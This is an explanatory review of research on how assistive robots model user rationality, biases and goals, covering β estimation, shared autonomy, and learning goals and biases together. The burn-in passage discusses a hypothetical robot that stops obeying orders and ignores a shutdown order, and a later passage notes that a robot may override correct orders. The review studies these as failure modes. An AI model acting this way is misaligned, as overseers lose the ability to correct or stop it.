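In a test of the method, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop.

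| What participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right θ with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from their own body | No | A low β for every θ |
| Keep away from their own body, from another starting point | No | A high β for avoiding the laptop, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right θ from all 12 |

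The last two rows show opposite failures. From the new starting point, some of the paths that avoided the participant's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot found an explanation that fit them well but was wrong. In the table task, the lowest-cost path brings the cup down to just above the table at once and then moves it along at that height. Most participants lowered it gradually, which looked like noise to the robot. A low β can therefore mean that the designer included the right preference but defined it differently from how people understand it.

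A designer also has to decide how low β must be to count as a warning. With a single good laptop demonstration, the robot's most likely β was about 100. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, two that came too close to the laptop lowered that value to about 1, but the robot still inferred the right θ.

### Comparing a push with the easiest one

The grid is too slow for a robot that must respond to a push while it is moving. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had already developed a faster estimate for this case, which depends on how much effort the user wastes. The robot calculates how the push would change each feature it knows about, then finds the gentlest push that would produce the same change:

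estimated β = k / (2 × (effort of the push − least effort needed))

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which the user can push. Suppose the user can push in two dimensions, sideways and down, and the robot's model includes only the cup's height. Someone who wants the cup away from their body pushes it 3 units sideways and 1 unit down. The effort is 3² + 1² = 10, but a downward push of 1 unit would have lowered the cup just as far with an effort of 1. The estimate is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11. If the person had pushed 3 units down and 1 sideways, the least effort would have been 9 and the estimate would have been 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1.

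The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability p that its features explain the push, based on recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then updates its weights:

new θ = old θ − step size × p × change in the features

An ordinary learning robot always uses p = 1. If p is 0.1, the robot changes θ by only a tenth as much, and at p = 0 it learns nothing from the push. Smaller updates matter because a push about something else usually alters the known features too. In recordings from 12 people, pushes meant to change a feature missing from the robot's model also considerably changed the features it included. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model included the feature a person was trying to correct.

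In the main study, another group of 12 participants corrected the arm as it carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct. When the feature was missing, estimating β significantly reduced regret, measured as the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired one. The methods did not differ significantly when the robot had the feature.

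Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β, but they didn't report that the robot completed the task more correctly or better understood what they wanted. This is to be expected, since avoiding a wrong lesson doesn't teach the robot what the user wants. The study had only 12 participants, 10 of whom had technical backgrounds. The 2020 paper reports the same study, so the two papers provide only one test of learning from pushes.

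### Keeping a distance from unpredictable people

A robot can use β in the same way when it only needs to predict where someone will go. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, study a small quadcopter that shares a room with a person on foot. The quadcopter assumes the person is walking directly to a known place. While they do, its estimate of β is high and it predicts a narrow path. If they swerve to avoid a coffee spill that the quadcopter doesn't know about, the estimate falls and the predicted positions spread out, so it leaves more room.

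The robot updates its belief over about ten values of β each time it observes the person. It also gives older observations less weight, much as a robot can do to allow for changing goals. When it plans its flight, it rejects any point where the probability of hitting the person is above 1%. It checks each moment separately, so the probability of a collision over the whole flight can exceed 1%. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the estimate optimistic, and they rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

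In one experiment, researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated quadcopter. They compared an estimated β with fixed values of 0.05, which makes the robot doubt all its predictions, and 10, which makes it trust them.

| Situation | Distance from the person with an estimated β | Flight time with an estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known place | Similar to both fixed values | Similar to both |
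| Person avoids an unknown spill | Larger than with either | Shorter than with either |
| Person visits known places, then an unknown one | Similar to both | Several seconds shorter than with either |

The method improved safety in only one of the three situations. It improved speed more consistently, because it doesn't have to leave extra room around someone who is walking predictably. The walks were recordings, so the people couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the results might have been different if they could have stepped out of its way.

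### Returning control and learning the goal

A robot that notices it doesn't understand the user must also decide how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might discard a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. This protects what the robot has already learned, but it could be a bad choice when the user is steering, because the unexplained input may be a correct command for a goal outside the set the robot considers.

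Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, respond to low confidence by giving the user control. Their robot describes each known goal with a cost function, which lets it compare simple destinations with skills such as pouring. It estimates a separate β for each goal from the cost that the user's detour has added:

estimated β = (steps so far × k) / (2 × extra cost)

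The extra cost is the cost so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest possible cost from the start. The method adds a constant to the extra cost so the estimate stays finite when a user steers perfectly. Dividing the extra cost by the number of steps would give an average per step, so users wouldn't look irrational just because a long task gave them more time to make mistakes.

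Suppose cost is path length in centimetres, and the hand can move in three dimensions and starts 40 cm from the cup. After ten steps it has travelled 20 cm and is 21 cm from the cup, so the detour has added 1 cm. The estimated β is 10 × 3 / (2 × 1) = 15. If the hand is instead 35 cm from the cup after travelling 20 cm, the detour has added 15 cm and the estimate is 10 × 3 / (2 × 15) = 1.

The robot then blends its motion towards the most likely goal with the user's input:

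user's share of control = 1 / β, or 1 if β is below 1

The user has only 7% of the control on the direct path, but full control on the indirect one. If β is low for every known goal, the robot also asks for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them with inverse reinforcement learning, and adds it to the set of known goals.

Zurek and colleagues use β to decide how much to help because the robot's belief in a goal can be high even when no known goal fits. In an expert case study on a simulated seven-jointed arm, they followed the best path to a goal the robot did not know. The robot's belief in one of its two known goals quickly rose to 1, and a rule based on this belief would have taken all control from the user. The estimated β stayed low for both goals, so the user kept full control.

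The case study also compared the method with distance-based blending, in which the robot takes more control as the hand approaches the predicted goal. When the user tried to reach an unknown goal or pour from a cup at an unknown place, their path passed near a known goal. The blending robot pulled the arm towards that goal, and the user had to fight it. Both methods worked when the goal was known.

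In the user study, 11 people controlled the simulated arm with a keyboard. They demonstrated each new task five times and then tried it again.

| Task | Compared with distance-based blending | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | About as good | Less effort and smaller errors |
| New tasks, before learning | Less effort and smaller errors | About the same |
| New destination, after learning | Not the main comparison | Less effort, but no gain in accuracy or efficiency |
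| Pouring, after learning | Not the main comparison | Less effort and more efficient motion |

Before learning, the method's benefit on new tasks was that it did not interfere with the user. Participants rated it poorly on those tasks until it had learned them. Blending produced more efficient motion than the other methods on the pouring task, but apparently because it forced people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring. A designer who judged assistance only by the smoothness of the arm's path would therefore have preferred blending.

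The participants were young, most had technical backgrounds, and they could not use a real robot arm because of COVID-19. They also gave demonstrations when the experimenters asked, whereas a user at home might object to giving five demonstrations of a task they want to do once.

### Proposing goals as the task goes on

A robot can avoid some of these failures by considering more goals before it has seen any demonstrations. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps generating new candidate goals. The method is a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with a changing set of weighted guesses, called particles. Each particle is a candidate goal, such as "open the oven".

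1. A camera system identifies the objects in the scene, and the robot turns their positions into a written description.
2. The language model reads the description and a history of completed and rejected goals, then proposes several possible next goals in parallel.
3. The robot groups proposals that mean the same thing and gives more initial weight to goals that the model proposed more often.
4. As the user moves the joystick, the robot increases the weight of goals whose assistance would move the arm in a similar direction.
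5. The language model later proposes another set, so likely goals can change once the oven is open.

To decide when it has enough proposals, the robot also estimates the chance that another would be new. If 2 out of 40 proposals appear only once, the estimate is 5%. The robot stops collecting proposals at this level and generally drops the goals that appeared once. The estimate measures how completely the robot has sampled the language model's ideas. It doesn't account for goals the user might have that the model never proposes.

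The robot checks whether the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the assistance for every proposed goal, rather than estimating β. If it does, the robot gives no help, and the mismatch informs the next set of proposals. The check is weak when the goals lie in several directions. With a cup directly to the left and a bottle directly to the right, no joystick direction is more than 90 degrees from both, so a user pushing towards the jar would never trigger the check.

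The robot's low share of control is a further safeguard. The robot helps only when one goal has a weight above 0.8, and even then it contributes just 10% of the motion. By the blending formula, the user can cancel that contribution by pushing the opposite way at about 11% of the robot's speed, so the user keeps control of the arm even when the robot infers the wrong goal.

Fu and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm with 12 participants in three scenes, comparing it with direct joystick control and two recent assistance systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS uses a pretrained robot model and lets the user state the goal aloud. CASPER uses a foundation model to guess the goal and then carries out a skill automatically. In the first two scenes, where the robot already had suitable skills, the new method succeeded more often and took less total time than either assistance system. Participants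 complained that SAPS resisted their inputs and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

In the third scene, the robot had no suitable skills and had to write code for them, using the participants' control of the arm as examples. The new method succeeded on every task by the third attempt, compared with about 67% for SAPS. However, participants repeated the third scene only with the new method, so some of its improvement may have come from their own practice. Overall, the new method was about as successful and as fast as direct control, but participants spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives.

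The study shows that the whole system is useful, but it doesn't isolate the value of proposing new goals. The robot's light touch and its ability to learn skills could account for much of the result. The researchers also put printed markers on the objects to prevent recognition errors. Such errors might cause the language model to propose goals for objects that aren't there.

### Testing the model on the first orders

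A robot that receives explicit orders can test its model before it starts to override any of them. Milli and colleagues propose a "burn-in" period, ten orders long in their simulation, during which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot also infers θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action based on that inference. If the actions nearly always match, it starts to combine the orders and act on what it infers from them. Otherwise, it stays obedient.

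The test works because a maximum-likelihood robot will follow a first order if any θ makes the ordered action best. Frequent mismatches between first orders and the robot's actions therefore suggest that the robot lacks a feature. For example, suppose a robot can carry water along paths of four, five or six steps, and its only feature is path length. The user orders the five-step path because it narrowly avoids a laptop. A robot that prefers short paths would take four steps and one that prefers long paths would take six, so no θ makes the five-step path best.

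In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than one that started inferring at once when both robots lacked features, and about as much when neither lacked any. The test also doesn't need the right β, because an error in β doesn't change which action a maximum-likelihood robot chooses.

But the test can miss a feature that matters. If only the four-step and six-step paths are available, a preference for short paths explains one order and a preference for long paths explains the other. The robot passes the test even if the user's choice depends entirely on the laptop, because the test doesn't check whether a single θ explains all the orders.

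Carey's objection to relying on a robot's own inference for safety also applies to this test, because it uses the same reward function and code that may contain the mistake. In Carey's sign-error example, an order to take the safe action would expose the fault, but only if that choice came up during the first ten orders. Otherwise the robot could pass the test, stop automatically obeying orders, and later ignore a shutdown order.

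A designer could repeat the test after the burn-in period to catch some problems that appear later. The robot would still need a reliable way to return to obedience, and a fault in the test could stop it from doing so.

### Clumsy users and convincing mistakes

A robot can't tell from a low β whether the user is clumsy or has a goal missing from its model. A clumsy user may need more help, while a user with a missing goal needs the robot to stop helping with the wrong one. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that someone who steers very erratically towards a known goal could seem to have a new one. In the earlier example, a tremor that adds 1.5 cm to the path at each of ten steps would reduce the estimated β to 1, and the robot would leave the user to manage alone.

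One remedy would be to measure the user's normal β on tasks where the robot already knows the goal, and treat only a fall below that level as a warning. The robot could also use the pattern of errors, which a single value of β does not capture. A tremor tends to push the hand in many directions, whereas someone reaching for a jar the robot doesn't know about keeps departing from the expected path in the same direction.

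A goal missing from the robot's model may also cause so few unexpected actions that they look like ordinary slips. Suppose the water-carrying robot knows only that the user prefers short paths, with a reward of −1 per step. The user takes a four-step path, or a six-step path when a laptop is in the way. If the laptop is there one evening in six, the best-fitting β is about 0.8, which doesn't seem alarming. If it is there every other evening, the best-fitting β is 0. The robot is most likely to notice the missing feature when it often changes the user's path, but taking the short path on a rare evening when the laptop is there can still ruin it.

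The extra features that Milli and colleagues recommend also give the robot more ways to explain behaviour it has misunderstood. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of goals makes it harder to detect when a goal is missing, and that the robot may need much more varied input to rule out every wrong explanation.

A robot that looks for varied input will miss a mistake that the user makes consistently. Someone who wants the bottle but has the joystick's directions backwards pushes left six times, just as someone who wants the cup would. In both cases, the robot in the first table would estimate a β of 5 and give the cup a probability of 0.998. It could discover the mistake only from other evidence, such as the user rejecting the cup or practising with an object that the robot knows they want.

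## Can a robot learn a user's biases and goals together?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot work out from behaviour alone, however much it observes, whether its user wants the cup, or wants the bottle but thinks the joystick works in reverse. To distinguish the two, the robot must also make assumptions about how the user decides.

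### One behaviour, many explanations

Like Chan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann model a user as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. To make the robot's job easier, they assume it already knows what the user will do in every situation. If the user always steers towards the cup, wherever it is, four very different accounts of the user would all predict that behaviour.

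| How the user decides | What the user wants | What the robot should fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Does what is best for their goal | The cup | The cup |
| Does what is worst for their goal | The bottle | The bottle |
| Steers towards the cup whatever they want | Could be anything | Impossible to tell |
| Considers only the reward for the next push | To push towards the cup, and nothing more | Nothing |

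Watching for longer doesn't help, because all four accounts predict the same behavior. Seeing the user hand back the cup wouldn't show which account is right either, since someone who always does the opposite of what they want would hand back a cup they wanted.

The proof is that, for any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces the user's behaviour. Watching the user in several settings can resolve the ambiguity that Villin and colleagues studied, but not this one, because a planner can ignore the reward in every setting.

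To apply Bayes' rule, the robot therefore needs a prior over planners as well as over goals. Suppose the user is either perfectly rational or perfectly perverse, and the robot gives the rational planner a prior of 0.99. One push to the left raises its belief that the user wants the cup from 0.50 to 0.99, and a thousand more don't change it. If the robot considered both planners equally likely, its belief would stay at 0.50 however many times the user pushed left.

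A robot that knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee a small loss. If the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, choosing by coin toss loses half the reward on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

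When several theories fit the facts, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the user's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself.
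2. The last two accounts in the table need little more than the behaviour plus a short instruction, so they are about as simple as any account can be.
3. An account that matches human judgements about the user's biases is longer. It has to include, for example, that six pushes to the left were a mistake, which isn't in the behaviour.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more characters, so the opposite of the sensible account is about as simple as the sensible account.

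The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the sensible account in one character. The argument therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, which have no agreed definition. But a designer who chose a language because it made the sensible account short would already be assuming the answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumption a "normative assumption", one about the reward or the planner that a robot cannot learn from observation. They point out that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. A robot could in principle use them too.

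### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Researchers have tried several assumptions, each with its own risk.

| Added assumption | What it rules out | Risk if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows the goal on some tasks, and the user has the same biases on others | Planners that don't fit the known goals | The robot applies the wrong bias to new tasks |
| The user is close to optimal | Planners that do the opposite of what the user wants | The robot mistakes a strong bias for a goal |
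| The bias has a known form | Planners without that form | The robot forces a different bias into that form |
| A judge can recognise mistakes | Accounts in which those choices were sound | The robot discounts real preferences |

Knowing some of the user's goals lets the robot study the bias separately. If the robot knows that a user wanted the cup, and the user steered towards it, the robot can rule out the perverse planner. Economists use the same approach. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players, whose reward when serving is 1 if they win the game and 0 if they don't. If researchers place some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could work out how the players thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning.

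### Learning the planner across many tasks

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner without deciding in advance which biases it might contain. They assumed that a user plans the same way on similar tasks. That isn't enough on its own, because a perverse user could be equally perverse on every task, so they tested two further assumptions.

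The planner was a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. When the robot knew the user's goals on some tasks, it trained the network to reproduce the user's behaviour on those tasks. It then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards on the other tasks until the network's behaviour matched the user's. When the robot knew none of the goals, it assumed that the user was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal users, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the real user.

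The researchers simulated 12 kinds of user on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six kinds made no random mistakes: an optimal user, a short-sighted one, one who was overconfident about where each move would lead, one who was underconfident, and two who gave extra weight to immediate rewards, only one of whom foresaw being tempted by small rewards along the way. The other six were the same users with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the available reward a robot would get by planning perfectly for the reward it had inferred. Each of the first two columns averages the paper's results for six kinds of user.

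| Robot's assumption | Users without noise | Noisy users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| User is Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, some goals known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, user close to optimal | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

Learning the planner did best overall, but mainly because each fixed assumption failed for one group of users. A designer who knew only whether the user was noisy could have picked the better fixed assumption and gotten results almost as good as those from learning the planner without known goals.

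Known goals helped more, by nearly eight points for noisy users. Most of that gain came from the two noisy users who gave extra weight to immediate rewards. The robot obtained about 99% of the reward for them, compared with 77% or less when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. It did worse for overconfident users, obtaining 82.1% for those without noise, compared with 87.5% when it assumed they were optimal.

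All four robots used the neural network, which only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, the score for optimal users rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the robot that learned the planner from known goals and 88.5% for the one that assumed a near-optimal user. (The paper's text gives 86.2% instead of 88.5%, but its full results list 86.2% for a different version of the algorithm.) They conclude that the approximation lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. This is fair for users without noise, but for the six noisy users the exact planner averaged only 48%, so exact planning helped little when the robot was wrong about the noise.

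The experiment also produced the failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof predicts. Without the initial training on optimal users, the robot that learned the planner and rewards together could predict what the user would do but had learned almost nothing useful about what the user wanted. It obtained just 2.6% of the reward, yet when the researchers moved the grids' walls, it predicted an optimal user's moves better than any other version, getting 72.4% right.

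These results came from 8,000 demonstrations, and the robot with known goals knew the goal in 7,000 of them. No assistive arm will get that many demonstrations from one user. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but learns to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. It still relies on the user behaving similarly on tasks where the reward is unknown.

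### Learning what the user thinks the controls do

A robot needs less data if it looks for one kind of bias. Reddy and colleagues, in their work on internal dynamics, assume that users plan well but may be wrong about what their actions do. Their method has five steps:

1. The robot records the user on tasks whose goals it knows.
2. It looks for one set of internal dynamics, shared by all the tasks, that would make the recorded actions probable for a Boltzmann-rational user.
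3. While searching, it also adjusts the value of each action on each task. A penalty keeps these values consistent with the Bellman update, calculated with the user's beliefs in place of the true dynamics and a softened maximum.
4. On a new task, it uses the internal dynamics to work out where the user expects their latest input to lead.
5. It takes the action that will really lead there.

Suppose the robot asks the user of the cup-and-bottle arm to reach for the cup, on the left, and the user pushes right three times. If the robot initially gave equal probability to the user having the joystick the right way round or backwards, then at β = 1 it now gives 95% probability to backwards. When the user later pushes left, the robot moves the arm right, even if it doesn't know which object the user wants.

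The robot can also use the internal dynamics to infer an unknown goal. After six pushes to the left, it gives the bottle a probability of 0.95, whereas a robot that took the pushes at face value would be almost certain that the goal was the cup.

One practice task may not be enough, because the robot could conclude that the user expects every action to lead straight to that task's goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several goals. They also tried limiting the beliefs the robot considers to mix-ups between actions, such as the user expecting "left" to do what "right" does. In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid, this limit helped when the user mixed up the actions in the same way everywhere, but its effects varied when the mix-up changed from place to place.

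Twelve people then played 45 rounds of Lunar Lander with the robot's help and 45 without it, in varying order. The robot compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which people's unassisted play made the most sense. Game speed mattered most, and people played as though the game were slower than it was. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often.

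| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" (out of 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" (out of 7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I enjoyed playing the game" (out of 7) | 3.92 | 5.92 |

This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that it worked by correcting people's beliefs. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study didn't include a version that simply slowed the craft down. A slower craft might have helped people who reacted slowly as much as people who wrongly believed the game was slow. The robot also learned each player's internal dynamics from the pooled games of earlier players. When the researchers later fitted a separate model to each player, they got the same result, so the study doesn't test whether the method can detect a misunderstanding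 peculiar to one person.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs stay fixed, so if a user learned how the joystick works through practice, the robot's model of that user would need recalibrating. Otherwise, the robot would keep reversing pushes that were now correct.

The practice tasks with known goals made a large difference. In a simulation, a robot that had to learn the rewards and the internal dynamics together, without those tasks, did better than chance but much worse. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) does learn both together, by assuming more about the form of the user's mistakes. Its simulated animal looks for food in two boxes and knows the rules of the task but has some of the numbers wrong. For example, it thinks that food appears in one box with a probability of 0.2 per step, when the real figure is 0.15. From the animal's choices, the method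 recovered both its false beliefs and what it gained or lost from each action. However, the animal made only the kinds of mistake that the method allows for, and a real user might make others.

### Fitting only β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) keep the Boltzmann model and learn only β. They learn it separately for demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and decisions about when to stop the robot, because someone may struggle to demonstrate a task with a joystick but find it easy to say which of two paths is better.

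For each kind of feedback, the robot tells the user what to aim for, collects feedback and chooses the β that makes that feedback most probable. It then uses this β when it doesn't know the goal. In simulations, the researchers compared how much reward the robot would lose with this fitted β, with a default β of 1 and with the true model of the user.

When the user was Boltzmann-rational but very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and nearly as well as the true model. It also beat the default for users who were short-sighted or cared mainly about the best moment, though it often did much worse than the true model. For optimists and pessimists, fitting β made no clear difference.

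Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when a robot can't estimate β well, because a single mistake by the user counts exponentially more against the true goal as the assumed β rises. Guessing low is sensible for learning a reward, but it can make a robot override correct orders, as in the nine-in-ten example. A robot could use a cautious β when it learns a lasting preference and still follow direct orders.

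Fitting β can also make a systematic bias look like ordinary clumsiness. Suppose a user has trouble moving the joystick left. When they want the cup, they push left and right equally often. When they want the bottle, they always push right. In calibration with equal numbers of tasks for each object, 75% of their pushes are correct, which gives a plausible β of about 1.1.

The user then wants the cup and pushes left five times and right five times. The robot's probability for the cup returns to 0.50, even though this user pushes left only when they want the cup. A model with a separate error rate for each direction would have identified the goal from the first push to the left. If the user instead reverses both directions, the best nonnegative β is 0. The robot then ignores the pushes, which is safer than treating them as correct but discards the information they carry about the goal.

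A designer can look for this problem by fitting β separately for different goals. If the values differ a lot, one β probably won't work for a new goal. Ghosal and colleagues found more variation for optimists than for short-sighted users. But consistent values don't guarantee success. For a very short-sighted user, β hardly varied and the Boltzmann model predicted behaviour almost perfectly, yet the robot did worse than one with the true model. It couldn't tell the rewards apart because nearly all of them explained the user's behaviour equally well.

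The fitted β also affects whether the robot should ask the user to demonstrate a path or compare two. At a high β, a demonstration reveals more because the user has chosen one path from many. At a low β, a comparison can be more useful, even if the user is no more reliable when comparing paths. The robot can choose two paths that would separate the goals it is considering, whereas a noisy demonstration may be uninformative.

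Seven people tested the method on a grid with slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and did no harm with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot also chose which kind of feedback to request. This supports estimating the reliability of a joystick and a stop button separately, though the sample is very small. The robot also had to give people artificial goals, and they may be more careful or less motivated with those than when they actually want a drink.

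### A separate β for each judgement

A user may be reliable on most questions and predictably wrong on a few. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies β from one judgement to the next in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high predicted reward. Standard RLHF uses the same β for every choice.

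In the new version, another language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, so the second has very little influence.

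The estimate of β depends on both the question and the answer the person chooses. In one well-known puzzle, people read about a politically active woman, Linda, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Most choose the second option, which can't be more probable because it is a special case of the first. The method lowers β for people who choose the second option but keeps it high for those who choose the first.

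Horter and colleagues tested this on a large set of questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated people's choices, with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. Before training, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β of 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while training with a varying β raised it to 67.6%. On a smaller set of questions, the varying β again did much better than a fixed one, but its gain over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

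The improvement depended heavily on how accurately the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its estimates. The judge and the labelled examples therefore supply the normative assumption about which choices are mistakes, because the method doesn't infer this from people's choices alone.

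Having a judge label choices as biased works best when a question has a correct answer, as the Linda puzzle does. A user who asks for a sugary drink may be giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, or may simply like sugary drinks. If the judge wrongly labels the request as biased, the robot will learn less from a genuine preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have shown that people become less rational. It would be safer for an assistive robot to ask the user about a suspected mistake than to quietly lower β.

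### Foresight that varies with the situation

Biases can also change from moment to moment, as when a driver plans less far ahead in heavy traffic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* assumes a person's reward stays the same while their foresight varies. The method learns one reward together with several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the value of what comes later. The method then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

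The researchers tested how often the method correctly predicted people's actions in new rounds of two simulated road tasks, one with 52 participants and the other with 47.

| Model | Crossing a road | Overtaking on a highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several planners, with fixed weights in each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several planners, with weights that vary by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
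| Behaviour cloning, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing foresight to vary within a round improved predictions by three or four points, but behaviour cloning, which doesn't try to separate goals from biases, was still more accurate. The new method's advantage is that it offers an explanation of the behaviour. On the crossing task, for example, the learned reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten kinds of situation examined, although participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. An assistive robot needs to distinguish what a user wants from what they are doing, because someone waiting for a gap in the traffic still wants to cross.

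It is much less clear that the method infers people's goals better than the standard one. The researchers gave the planners equal weight while learning the reward and fitted the weights for each situation only afterwards, so the part of the model that varies with the situation couldn't have changed the inferred reward. The new and standard methods also inferred similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task, not far from the correlations between repeated runs of the same method.

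The tasks had scoring rules, but participants may have cared about other things too, so nobody knows which method came closer to their real goals. Researchers could find out more by giving participants different goals, hiding them from the robot, and checking whether a model with variable foresight identifies the goals more often.

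## How good are human models trained on recorded behaviour?

On the two road tasks, behaviour cloning predicted people's actions better than any model designed to separate goals from biases. A designer could therefore record people doing a task, train a model to predict their next action, and let the assistant practise with that simulated person, all without a theory of the user. The simulation is needed because reinforcement learning takes far more practice than real people could provide.

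Training a simulated person on recorded behaviour removes the need to choose β or list the user's biases. But the simulated person is still a human model, and the assistant will learn to suit that model even if it doesn't resemble the user.

### Practising with a clone in a kitchen

An early test of the idea used the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) doubted that agents trained only with copies of themselves would work well with people. A partner's mistake can lower the shared score, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game can only help. In one of their examples, an agent picks a branch where it expects its partner to secure 8 points for them both, but the partner makes a mistake and the pair gets 1.

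In their simplified version of the game, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, most of them designed to make the players obstruct or depend on each other. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings into two halves, and trained one clone on each. The agent practised with the first clone, and the second stood in for a real person in the tests.

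Agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a varied population of other agents, scored very well when paired with agents trained the same way. When paired with the second clone, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the first clone did much better, though not as well as one trained with the second clone.

Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some cases, a person paired with it also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

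A possible reason is visible in the recordings from one kitchen. The self-trained agent used only one of two pots and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other, whereas the clone-trained agent used both pots.

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out their partner's habits during the game, which the clone couldn't do. They think it unlikely that the clone helped merely because its erratic play taught the agent to cope with any partner. One reason is that the population-trained agents had also trained with varied partners and still did badly.

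### Inferring a house from 10^400 possibilities

The Overcooked agents already knew that their partner wanted soup, but the assistant in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has to infer its partner's goal. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each of the grid's 1,100 positions can hold one of ten block types, counting air. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies of assistance games. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

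The assistant can't list the houses, so a neural network estimates the probability of each block type at each position. The assistant combines this with a search:

1. The network reads the history of both players' actions, estimates the finished house and predicts the person's next action.
2. The search tries out an action for the assistant and samples a response from the predicted human actions.
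3. The network updates its estimate of the house in light of that imagined response, and the search continues from there.
4. After many such trials, the assistant takes an action that the search favoured.

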